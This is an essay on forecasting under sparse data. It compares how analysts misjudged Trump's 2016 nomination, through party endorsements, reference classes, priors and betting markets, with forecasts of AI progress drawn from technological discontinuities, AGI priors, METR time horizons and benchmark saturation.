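The book's measure made agreement look stronger than it was because it counted each candidate's share of the endorsements made and ignored everyone who stayed silent. If ten of fifty governors endorse someone and nine of them choose the same candidate, that candidate has 90% of the endorsements but the support of only 18% of governors.

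Wayne Steger tried to correct for this in *Conditional Arbiters* (2016), which used endorsements by governors, senators and representatives in open nominations from 1984 to 2016. It found that these officials participated less, and agreed less, than reported by Cohen and colleagues, whose data also included activists, interest groups and local officials. Nobody knows how many such endorsers there could have been, so Steger's correction works only for the elected officials he counted.

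*The Second Great Populist Wave in the turbulent 2016 presidential nominations* (Steger 2017) gives the 2016 figures. The two ways of counting gave similar results for the Democrats. Clinton had 97% of the endorsements and the support of 84% of the officials who could have endorsed. Among Republicans, only 34.2% of officials endorsed anyone before the Iowa caucuses.

| Republican candidate | Share of endorsements made | Share of all possible endorsements |
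|---|---|---|
| Jeb Bush | 27.0% | 9.3% |
| Marco Rubio | 23.5% | 8.1% |
| Ted Cruz | 15.7% | 5.4% |
| Donald Trump | 0% | 0% |

Fewer than one in ten of his party's top officials had endorsed Bush when commentators were calling him the choice of the establishment.

The Republican silence was not unusual. Steger found that in half of the open nominations since 1984, most elected officials endorsed nobody before the voting. Among Democrats, a majority backed the eventual nominee only in 2000 and 2016. Steger concluded that party leaders unite when the party's factions are getting along and someone in the race already has strong national support in polls taken three and four years before the election. The Republicans met neither condition. No Republican polled above 20% in 2013 or 2014, and the party was split between its leadership and the Tea Party, a movement that opposed compromise with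 President Obama.

Steger's second condition casts doubt on the book's central estimate. Cohen and colleagues found that polls had little effect on endorsements, but they began measuring in the year before the election, when party leaders may already have noticed who was popular. If so, the endorsements partly reflect earlier polls, and the party has less independent power than the book suggests.

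A forecaster who relied on *The Party Decides* in 2015 could have made either of two errors. The theory might be false, in which case even a united party could not have stopped Trump. Or it might be true of united parties, and the forecaster wrongly assumed that Republicans would unite.

The Republican race doesn't show whether a united party would have beaten Trump, because the party never united. The Democratic race fits the theory, since Clinton had nearly all the endorsements and beat Bernie Sanders. But Noel went further in July 2015, writing that party leaders had at least enough power to stop Trump. That was a claim about what leaders would manage to do, and it was wrong. Azari also argued that political scientists had misjudged the behaviour of a small number of leaders more than the mood of voters, and the behaviour of a few people is harder to predict than that of millions.

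To illustrate the distinction, suppose Trump had a 2% chance of winning the nomination if party leaders united against him and a 25% chance if they did not.

| Chance that leaders unite | Trump's overall chance |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3% |
| 70% | 9% |
| 20% | 20% |

A forecaster can hold the same theory in all three rows of the table. By the end of 2015 most Republican officials had endorsed nobody, so the forecaster should have been shifting toward the lower rows.

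The theory's defenders can excuse any failure by saying that the party did not decide, so the condition is useful only if someone can tell in advance whether it will hold. In a manuscript submitted in 2014, ten months before Trump entered the race, Steger correctly predicted that Democratic leaders would unite behind Clinton and that Republican leaders would not unite. He did not predict Trump's victory, but a later forecasting model that used his measure picked both nominees.

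Silence among officials was not enough to predict an outsider's win, however. Wiltse's *Making it Visible* reports that 73% of Republican members of Congress endorsed a candidate before Iowa in 2000, 47% in 2008, 31% in 2012 and 40% in 2016. In 2012, when the share was lowest, Mitt Romney won, and he was the favourite of the officials who did endorse. Someone who had seen only the figures up to 2012 could reasonably have expected the officials' favourite to win again in 2016. Wiltse argues that officials stay silent because endorsing early is good for the party but risky for the individual, who may back a loser and anger voters at home.

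Cohen, Karol and colleagues (2016) replied that October in *Party Versus Faction in the Reformed Presidential Nominating System*. They accepted that party regulars were having more trouble than in the 1980s and 1990s, and blamed new political media, the flood of early money into campaigns, and conflict among factions. They also returned to the political scientist Nelson Polsby, who argued in 1983 that primaries would reward candidates with an intense following in one faction, because no convention would force the party to compromise. Their book had argued that party leaders learned to avoid this outcome. They now argued that leaders had done so under conditions that no longer held.

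Noel's 2018 study uses three surveys of Republican activists, each with 500 people, taken between July 2015 and January 2016. The activists were less opposed to Trump than party leaders were, and far fewer of them supported Bush. So forecasters who said that "the party" hated Trump were describing its office-holders more than its activists, whom the book also counts as members.

### Candidates who resembled Trump

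Besides studying past endorsements, forecasters looked at how earlier candidates who resembled Trump had done. In his May 2016 account of his mistake, Silver put their record at 0 for 6 or 0 for 8, depending on whom he included. Other commentators had their own lists. These are some of the names that came up most often.

| Candidate | Why the case looked similar | How it differed from Trump's |
|---|---|---|
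| Gary Hart, 1988 | Led early polls without party support | Scandal ended his lead in 1987 |
| Mario Cuomo, 1992 | Led early polls | Never entered the race |
| Pat Buchanan, 1996 | Ran against the party's leaders on immigration | Bob Dole led the national polls |
| Howard Dean, 2004 | Insurgent who led before Iowa | Had more endorsements than any rival |
| Rudy Giuliani, 2008 | Led for much of 2007 with few endorsements | Lost most of his lead before the voting |
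| Herman Cain, 2012 | Outsider who surged in the polls | Led only briefly |
| Newt Gingrich, 2012 | Led nationally late in 2011 | Led only briefly |

According to The Washington Times (2016), Silver told CNN that he had expected Trump to "flame out" like Cain. A reader quoted by Wang (2016) in *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* pointed out that nobody in the 2012 race had kept a lead for nearly as long as Trump. The comparison was sensible in August 2015 but became worse with each month that Trump stayed ahead.

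These lists also leave out the winners, so they give a base rate of zero by construction. McGovern and Carter were outsiders with little party support, and both won the nomination. Silver's count has no winners, so it must exclude them. Starting in 1980 is defensible because candidates had learned the rules by then, but doing so removes every success from the record.

Zero wins in eight attempts does not mean the chance of winning is zero, so a forecaster needs a starting belief, or *prior*, to combine with the count. A prior can be expressed as a set of imaginary earlier cases, with *a* wins and *b* losses. After *s* wins in *n* real attempts, the estimate is then (*s* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*). The rule of succession uses one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, which amounts to treating every possible success rate as equally likely at the start. The *Jeffreys prior*, named after the British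 statistician Harold Jeffreys, uses half a win and half a loss, so the real cases count for more.

A commenter on Wang's site suggested a third option. There were about sixteen Republican candidates, so the natural starting point might be 1 in 16. A forecaster could treat that as one imaginary win and fifteen losses, or hold the same average much more loosely, giving it the weight of only two imaginary cases.

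| Prior | 0 wins in 6 | 0 wins in 8 | 2 wins in 10, with McGovern and Carter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 12.5% | 10% | 25% |
| Jeffreys | 7.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| 1 in 16, weight of 16 cases | 4.5% | 4.2% | 11.5% |
| 1 in 16, weight of 2 cases | 1.6% | 1.3% | 17.7% |

Silver's revised estimate of 10 to 12% is close to the top row, but the same eight failures support estimates anywhere from 1.3% to 10%, including his original 2%. The top row also starts from a 50% chance for an insurgent, which is far too high in a field of seventeen. Estimates of when AGI will arrive that count the years without it have the same weakness.

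Wang objected to the revised figure because choosing a prior takes judgment. He wrote that a precise-looking "10-12%" creates "the appearance of rigor, but not the substance." He faulted Silver only for presenting judgment as the result of a calculation, not for using it. The table supports him, but it also suggests that the choice of prior matters less than the choice of cases, since adding McGovern and Carter at least doubles every number in the table.

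### The base rate that forecasters neglected

Another reference class, candidates who had led the national polls for a long time, was available throughout the race. Between 1980 and 2012, five Republicans led for most of the year before Iowa. Ronald Reagan in 1980, George H. W. Bush in 1988, Dole in 1996 and George W. Bush in 2000 won the nomination, and Giuliani lost in 2008. By the rule of succession, four wins out of five gives a 71% chance of winning.

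A count based on high support just before the voting gives an even higher figure. *Two ways to estimate primary outcomes without polls* (Wang, 2016) reports that all six Republicans with more than 40% in the polls won the nomination, as did six of seven Democrats, with Clinton in 2008 the exception at 42%. Twelve out of thirteen gives 87%, though Trump did not pass 40% until late January.

By December 2015, one reasonable reference class gave Trump about a 10% chance of the nomination and another gave him about 71%. Neither was obviously right. The four long-standing poll leaders who won also had more endorsements than any rival, so the effect of their polling cannot be separated from the effect of party support. Giuliani had few endorsements and lost. Cohen and colleagues had already observed in 2008 that from 1980 to 2004 no front-runner in the national polls had stayed in front without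 strong support from party insiders.

Since 1980, perhaps two candidates had held a long lead without party support, Hart and Giuliani, and neither won the nomination. Laplace's formula gives a 25% chance of winning after zero wins in two cases. But Hart had dropped out and Giuliani had lost most of his lead before anyone voted. No Republican or Democrat since 1980 had reached the Iowa caucuses as Trump did, with a six-month lead and no endorsements from governors or members of Congress. With no past cases, the formula gives 50%, which is only its starting assumption.

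The researchers' 2003 estimates pointed toward Trump by that stage. In their model, each extra point in the polls before Iowa predicted 0.68 more percentage points of delegates, and each extra point of endorsements predicted 0.60 more. Trump's 41% in the polls corresponds to about 28 points of delegates, and Bush's 27% of endorsements to about 16. Bush would therefore have needed about 17% in the polls to match Trump, but he had been at 10% in July and had fallen since. This calculation is rough because it uses Steger's endorsement figures in a model built on a broader count, and the model comes from races in which polls and endorsements usually agreed. Still, these estimates did not imply that a candidate without endorsements had no chance.

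Many of the sceptics were more guilty of base-rate neglect than the early believers in Trump who were usually accused of it. They put heavy weight on how outsiders and party favourites had fared in about a dozen past contests, and very little on how poll leaders had fared in the same contests. Those who expected Trump to fade because he reminded them of Herman Cain were also judging by resemblance to one memorable case, a habit that base rates are supposed to correct.

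The charge is much weaker for August than for December, because in August Trump had led for only a few weeks. Wang, who admitted to a similar mistake about the 2014 congressional elections, thought commitment was the problem. Analysts had reasonably turned to *The Party Decides* when polls were not yet informative, and then found it hard to accept the polls once they were.

A forecaster who gave equal weight to the 10% rate for insurgents and the 71% rate for poll leaders would have put Trump's chance at about 40%. Giving the insurgents' rate nine times the weight of the poll leaders' rate would have produced 16%. To reach the 12 or 13% that Silver gave in early January, a forecaster using these two rates would have had to give the insurgents' rate about 96% of the weight and the poll leaders' rate about 4%.

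## Records of technical progress

Forecasters of the 2016 nomination had about a dozen modern contests to learn from, and none included a candidate like Trump. Forecasters of AI capability jumps have much more material, including centuries of data on ships, bridges and explosives, but they still have to decide which of it resembles AI. In an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, the superforecaster Robert de Neufville suggests comparing an unprecedented event with similar events that are more routine. He thinks even a loose comparison is better than none, though it helps less as the resemblance weakens.

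### Jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that had improved suddenly, to learn how likely AI was to do the same. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for data and chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump. Because this process favored trends with jumps, the resulting frequencies are a loose upper limit for technologies in general.

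The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, a quantity stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of growth at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the invention came 95 years early. They recorded every jump that came more than ten years early and classed those at least a hundred years early as large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

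"Discontinuous progress in history: an update" found 88 jumps in technical progress, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all 14. One was the first nuclear weapon. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The 1945 weapon was about 4,500 times as powerful. Some equally famous inventions caused no jump. For example, US syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely.

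*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports several base rates for large, robust jumps. The last column below shows what two of them would imply for a single AI trend.

| Way of counting | Rate of large, robust jumps | Implied chance for one AI trend |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% | |
| Per trend, per year | 0.1% | 1% over ten years |
| Per new data point | 1.4% | 13% in one year, if AI sets ten records that year |
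| Share of all progress | 14% | |

The study's two rates therefore give estimates for one year of AI that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and neither fits well. The rate per data point fits poorly because many of the old trends have few points, so a single point could cover decades of work, while AI laboratories set new records every few weeks. The yearly rate has the opposite problem because it includes long periods when little happened. When AI Impacts pooled all the years of all the trends, the yearly rate fell to about 0.02%, largely because some records go back thousands of years.

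Measuring jumps in years of progress can miss large, sudden gains when a technology is improving quickly. If an AI ability doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a 145,000-fold improvement. A system that improved a hundredfold overnight would be less than four years ahead of its trend, so AI Impacts, which counted only jumps of at least ten years, would not have recorded it.

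This is why the study's two AI trends are weak evidence that AI progress is smooth. From 1984 to 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs were never more than ten years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in 2012, wasn't either, but the researchers had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. The study reasonably supports giving very low odds to a century of AI progress arriving at once, but it doesn't give a base rate for smaller jumps that would still surprise almost everyone.

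### Jumps and crossed thresholds

Some of the jumps in the study were predictable. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Their flight represented about 350 years of progress in crossing speed at once.

Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could already fly at about the speed of a record-setting liner of 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross the ocean. Aeroplanes gradually improved in speed and range for sixteen years, and when their range reached the width of the ocean, the record for crossing it reflected all the improvement in speed at once.

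A *crossed threshold* is a point on a steady trend where the consequences change abruptly. Forecasters can predict it from the trend, unlike a capability jump. Someone who had plotted the range of aeroplanes, for example, could have predicted roughly when they would cross the Atlantic. Grace thinks forecasters could have predicted the first intercontinental missile in the same way. A missile that coasts most of the way has to fly very fast to cross an ocean, and the speed of rockets was rising faster than the speed of planes.

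Trump's nomination also had a threshold. His support in national polls rose quickly but not abruptly, more than doubling between July 2015 and January 2016. But once winner-take-all voting began in March, even a narrow lead in a state could win all of its delegates. Tuchfarber understood this well but misjudged how far Trump's support would rise.

AI forecasters have the opposite problem. They have decent trends, but nobody has published rules that give the level at which an AI system can, for example, run a research project without help. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, which comes from people who expect AI to be extremely dangerous, makes the same point. It accepts that extending a steady trend for another year or two often works, but the hard part is knowing which level corresponds to an important event.

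### A prior for something that has never happened

Some forecasters ask about AGI directly. Nobody has built it, so its record consists entirely of failures, like the record of insurgent candidates that Silver counted. The rule of succession works badly on such a record. Applied in 1956, with each year counted as a trial, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years.

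Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced the rule's starting assumption with a more plausible one. His report for Open Philanthropy defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then made three choices:

- **Start date.** He began counting in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name.
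- **Trial.** In the simplest version, one trial is one calendar year of AI research.
- **First-trial probability.** This is the chance that the first year of research would have succeeded. He put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure, after comparing AGI with other ambitious goals in science, technology and mathematics.

A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 amounts to starting with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + *n*). By the end of 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364, or about 0.3%. For the sixteen years from 2021 through 2036, the same method gives a chance of 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%.

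| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 2021 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (rule of succession) | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The 64 real failures have little effect compared with the 299 imaginary ones, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, much as the estimates for insurgents depended on the prior. Davidson acknowledged this and reported a range.

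Counting calendar years as trials also ignores the field's growth. Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) therefore tried other kinds of trial, such as a fixed amount of research work or a fixed increase in the computing power that developers use. If effort grows quickly, the years to 2036 contain many more trials than the same number of years in the 1960s, and the odds of AGI rise. Taking these versions together, Davidson gave AGI about an 8% chance by 2036, with other plausible choices producing 1% to 18%. The central estimate for 2100 was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

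*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, repeated attempts that each either succeed or fail. Only the failures change the model's estimate, so a year without AGI in 1975, when research had slowed down, counts the same as one in 2025, when systems were improving every month.

An 8% chance of AGI by 2036 is acceptable as a starting estimate, even though it leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do since 1956. Forecasters would repeat the mistake of 2016 if they kept using it as their forecast after better evidence had arrived.

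### What two AI winters taught

AI research went through two *AI winters*, in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, when funders lost interest after researchers had promised too much. In January 2017 Scott Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Heuristics Work Until They Don’t* that AI researchers he had talked to said recent progress had surprised everyone in the field. They blamed the winters, from which they had concluded that AI would never advance as fast as people expected.

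Alexander asked how much to infer from two disappointments. If an era is equally likely to exceed, meet or miss expectations, two eras in a row have a 22% chance of both exceeding them or both missing them by luck. He then compared three explanations: researchers are too optimistic, and progress falls short of their predictions 80% of the time; they are too pessimistic, and it falls short 10% of the time; or they are unbiased, and it falls short a third of the time.

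| Explanation | Belief at the start | After one disappointing era | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers are too optimistic | 25% | 51% | 73% |
| Researchers are too pessimistic | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| Researchers are unbiased | 50% | 43% | 25% |

Weighting the three explanations by the last column gives a 67% chance that the next era will also disappoint and a 33% chance that it won't. Alexander called the numbers "completely made up" and said his maths was probably wrong, but it is right to within a percentage point. The 33% includes eras that merely meet expectations. The chance of progress beating expectations, which is what happened, is about 17%.

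The researchers had some reason to expect another disappointment, but the same reasoning implied a one-in-six chance of the opposite. They were wrong to treat a two-to-one bet as a rule. Alexander's evidence for this is only a few conversations, but the pattern closely matches 2015. Forecasters who expected Trump to fade like the insurgents of 2012 were relying on three candidates in one race, with the same voters and the same eventual winner, so they had little more than one case.

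### Extending the trend

Forecasters can now consult a measured trend in AI progress, which the researchers who remembered the AI winters could not. The best-known one is published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It tracks each system's *time horizon*, the length of task the system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long skilled people take. The tasks are mostly in software. In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at about an hour.

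METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeats an earlier estimate that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Progress since 2024 looked faster, with a doubling time closer to four months, but that estimate was based on fewer models. Forecasts using the two rates are similar at first but differ greatly later.

| Date | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | What METR measured |
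|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour | About 1 hour |
| January 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | About 5 hours |
| November 2026 | 7 hours | 32 hours | Up to 27 hours, on harder tasks |
| March 2030 | 380 hours | 33,000 hours | |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the November figure of 27 hours and estimates that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. By then METR had added much longer tasks because the best models were close to finishing the old ones. The figure therefore can't be compared exactly with the earlier trend, and the same models might have scored higher on the old tasks. Even so, it is about four times what the seven-month trend predicted.

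Choosing whether to fit a trend to every model since 2019 or only to recent ones is also a reference-class decision, like choosing whether to start the record of nominations in 1972 or 1980. Using the longer record was defensible in March 2025 but harder to defend by January 2026, when METR's new estimates gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from the one-hour time horizon measured in March 2025, those rates would give about 25 hours and 115 hours in November 2026. The recent record was a better guide than the longer one, but its most recent part gave a forecast that was much too high.

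*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, put the growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. The slowdown had not arrived by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still growth of about ten times a year.

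Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and later joined METR, made a more modest forecast from the same data. In January 2026 she thought the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her own median at 24 hours because the pace seemed to be increasing. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that a new model had reached about 12 hours by February and called her forecasts much too conservative. But the uncertainty range for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The 27 hours in November is close to her first forecast, although the harder tasks make it impossible to know whether that forecast was right.

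*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, allows for errors in the human completion times. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon estimate.

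Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, GPT-4 was at about 4 minutes in 2023, so part of the apparent speed-up after 2023 may come from models crossing this easy stretch. That effect can't explain the growth since March 2025, which started from an hour.

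These trends have been fast, with few sudden jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought much larger training runs might push the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. He instead found that progress was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

A narrower measure may have jumped a year later. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns the time horizon for tasks that a system completes without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, they estimated its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all their tasks. If it is right, a level they expected around 2030 arrived more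 than three years early. Most people would consider that a real capability jump, but it would be far too small for AI Impacts to have counted.

### How a steady trend can look like a jump

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, started with 48 research-level problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Someone who saw only those two scores would think AI had made a sudden leap in mathematics.

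The scores in between rose. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the revised problems, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% and Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8%, according to a table that the software company Vellum took from OpenAI's announcement.

A percentage score also exaggerates the middle of a climb. Suppose the odds that a system solves a typical problem double every six weeks, at a perfectly steady rate. At 5% the odds are 1 to 19, and they rise like this:

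| Months since launch | Odds of solving a problem | Score | Gain over three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% | |
| 3 | 4 to 19 | 17% | 12 points |
| 6 | 16 to 19 | 46% | 28 points |
| 9 | 64 to 19 | 77% | 31 points |
| 12 | 256 to 19 | 93% | 16 points |

A forecaster who extended the first three months in a straight line would predict a score of 55% after a year, while the steady process gives 93%. The real scores rose more slowly than this at the start and faster later, and Epoch changed some of the problems along the way. But fairly steady improvement on a test with a narrow range of difficulty is enough to explain most of the apparent leap.

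OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the original 48 problems, but Epoch's own check showed no sign that this gave the company's models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch had kept secret and 25% of the others.

The test has since stopped being useful for measuring progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Tier 4 as saturated, meaning that it has no problems left that the model can't solve. The next model's score will be nearly the same whether it is slightly or vastly better at mathematics. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI has some version of this problem. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no AI scale has equal steps, so whether a new model looks like a big leap or a small increment depends on the scale. The Tier 4 results support this argument, since they look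 like a leap in percentages and much more like a steady climb in odds.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by asking about a threshold and saying why it matters. "Will a model score above 50% on Tier 4 by a given date?" is a clear question, but nothing in particular happens in the world at 50%. The score also passes through the middle of the range so quickly that a small error about the rate of improvement can make a forecast badly wrong.

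### Polls, trends and what they measure

In 2015, sceptics gave more weight to a few loosely similar candidates than to polls that directly measured Trump's support. Forecasters repeat this mistake if they disregard a measured trend in AI because of the AI winters or seventy years without AGI. The mistake is harder to justify with AI, because METR and Epoch test new models as they come out, while nobody could test Trump's polling lead until people voted.

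Success on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work, a concern similar to Tuchfarber's doubt about turnout. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train systems very effectively on such tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warned that progress in other abilities might not have accelerated as much.

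METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that the gap grew between June and October.

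At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 33 is only about twenty months of progress. If the gap stayed the same size, real work would follow the same trend less than two years behind. Naam's finding that the gap is growing is a more serious objection than its size, because it means that real work is improving more slowly than the tests. Four months of data isn't enough to tell whether the gap will keep growing.

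Polls became more reliable as the voting approached, while an AI trend is most useful for forecasting the next year or two and becomes less useful with each further year. Forecasts based on the two doubling times for METR's time horizon differed by a factor of about four after twenty months and almost ninety after five years.

The history of other technologies becomes useful again over longer periods. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had sharply changed their rate of progress at least once, and in 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking, but it suggests that a forecaster who sees AI jump ahead of its trend should expect more fast progress to follow. In 2015, by contrast, many forecasters expected Trump's surge to fade.

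## Prices in betting markets

Bettors also expected Trump's surge to fade, although they could read the polls. For most of 2015, betting prices were about as wrong as newspaper columns. Supporters of betting markets argue that prices should be better forecasts because people think harder when they can lose money, and careless bettors eventually lose theirs and leave.

### How a price becomes a probability

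In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. The price in cents can be read as a percentage chance, as Computational Complexity's *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026) explains. Someone who gives Trump a 50% chance expects the contract to pay 50 cents on average, so they would buy it at 40 cents and sell it at 60. Many such trades move the price toward the traders' overall view, weighted by how much each bets.

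Bookmakers quote prices as odds. Odds of 15/8 mean that a bettor who stakes $8 wins $15 on top of the stake. Such bets break even if they win 8 times out of 23, or about 35% of the time. The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite* gives the odds in mid-January 2016 on Betfair, a British betting exchange, where Trump had just become the favourite for the first time.

| Candidate | Odds | Calculation | Chance |
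|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 15/8 | 8 ÷ 23 | 34.8% |
| Rubio | 11/5 | 5 ÷ 16 | 31.3% |
| Cruz | 7/2 | 2 ÷ 9 | 22.2% |

Betfair rounded these down to 34%, 31% and 22%. They leave about 12% for everyone else.

Only one candidate can win, so the contracts on all of them should cost about $1 in total. They sometimes cost much more. *Understanding market functionality and trading success* (Schmitz and Rothschild, 2019) found that prices in the Republican Iowa caucuses market on PredictIt, a US exchange, once added up to more than $2. At that total, a price of 40 cents meant a chance of about 20%.

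PredictIt's own rules caused much of the excess. A trader who thought the whole field was overpriced could bet against several candidates at once, and at most one of those bets could lose. But PredictIt held the full cost of every bet, so these traders ran out of money before they had pushed prices down. On December 1, 2015, it began holding only the most a trader could lose across the whole market, and the total fell to between $1.10 and $1.20.

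On January 21, 2016, Trump's nomination contract cost 48 cents on PredictIt, while Betfair's odds implied a 40% chance, according to The Daily Beast's *Bookies* (2016). If PredictIt's nomination prices added up to about as much as its Iowa prices, the same correction turns 48 cents into a 40 to 44% chance, roughly in line with Betfair.

### Bush, then Rubio, then Trump

*Do betting markets outperform election polls?* (Wood 2016) compares national polls with betting prices in five recent primary contests, using 18 bookmakers for 2016. Bush led all the betting markets until October 2015, long after his poll numbers had fallen to single digits. Rubio then replaced him as the favourite, although Trump had led every national poll for months. Bettors did not clearly favour Trump until January. At one point in the summer of 2015, a winning $1 bet on Trump would have earned nearly $350 on Betfair,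 which implies a chance of about 0.3%, lower than Silver's 2%.

When Cruz won Iowa, Trump's price fell by more than 30 points, then recovered after he won New Hampshire the following week. A fall that large can be reasonable. Suppose Trump had a 50% chance of the nomination before Iowa and a 60% chance of winning the caucuses. If losing them cut his chance of the nomination to 20%, winning them should have raised it to 70% (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50). Bettors who shared Tuchfarber's doubts about turnout had good reason to treat the first vote as a major test. But bettors also misjudged that vote, since PredictIt's prices implied that Trump would probably win it until a few hours before the market closed.

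Wood used r-squared to measure how well polls and market prices predicted results. It is 0 if the forecasts explain none of the differences in outcomes and 1 if they explain all of them. Polls scored 0.57 and markets 0.61, a small advantage for bettors, who could see the polls and add anything else they knew. From 100 to 200 days before the first primary, polls did significantly better than markets. In the 2016 race, that period ran from roughly late July to the start of November, when bettors preferred Bush and then Rubio.

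Betting markets had one clear success, in 2012. While Republican insurgents took turns leading the polls, bettors kept Romney in front for more than a year before New Hampshire, except for a short period when they favored Santorum. Disregarding a surge in the polls was right in 2012 but wrong in 2016, and five contests are too few to show how often it works.

### Why bettors underrated Trump

Betting against protest candidates had been profitable, and Wood thinks this may have encouraged bettors to do it again. A bet against a candidate priced at 10 cents costs 90 cents and earns 10 if the candidate loses. Silver counted up to eight earlier insurgents, none of whom won. Betting against all eight at that price would have earned 80 cents, and a ninth bet, against Trump, would have lost 90. If one such candidate in ten wins, these bets break even in the long run, but there is still a 43% chance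 (0.9⁸) that the first eight all make money.

Wood also suggested that bettors hesitated to contradict informed opinion. Rajiv Sethi, an economist who had studied political betting, told The Daily Beast that people who had publicly said Trump couldn't win felt very comfortable betting against him. He attributed Trump's rise in the markets to "the breakdown of the narrative that he couldn't possibly win," but said nobody yet knew whether prices or public perceptions had moved first. Rothschild, the co-author of the PredictIt study, gave a more mechanical reason, that time was running out for the predicted collapse.

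The writer Daniel Bier instead blamed US regulation, arguing that limits on betting had left US markets to a small group of traders who read the same stories and talked to one another. PredictIt did cap each trader's risk at $850 per contract, and it took 10% of the profit on each winning trade and 5% of all money withdrawn.

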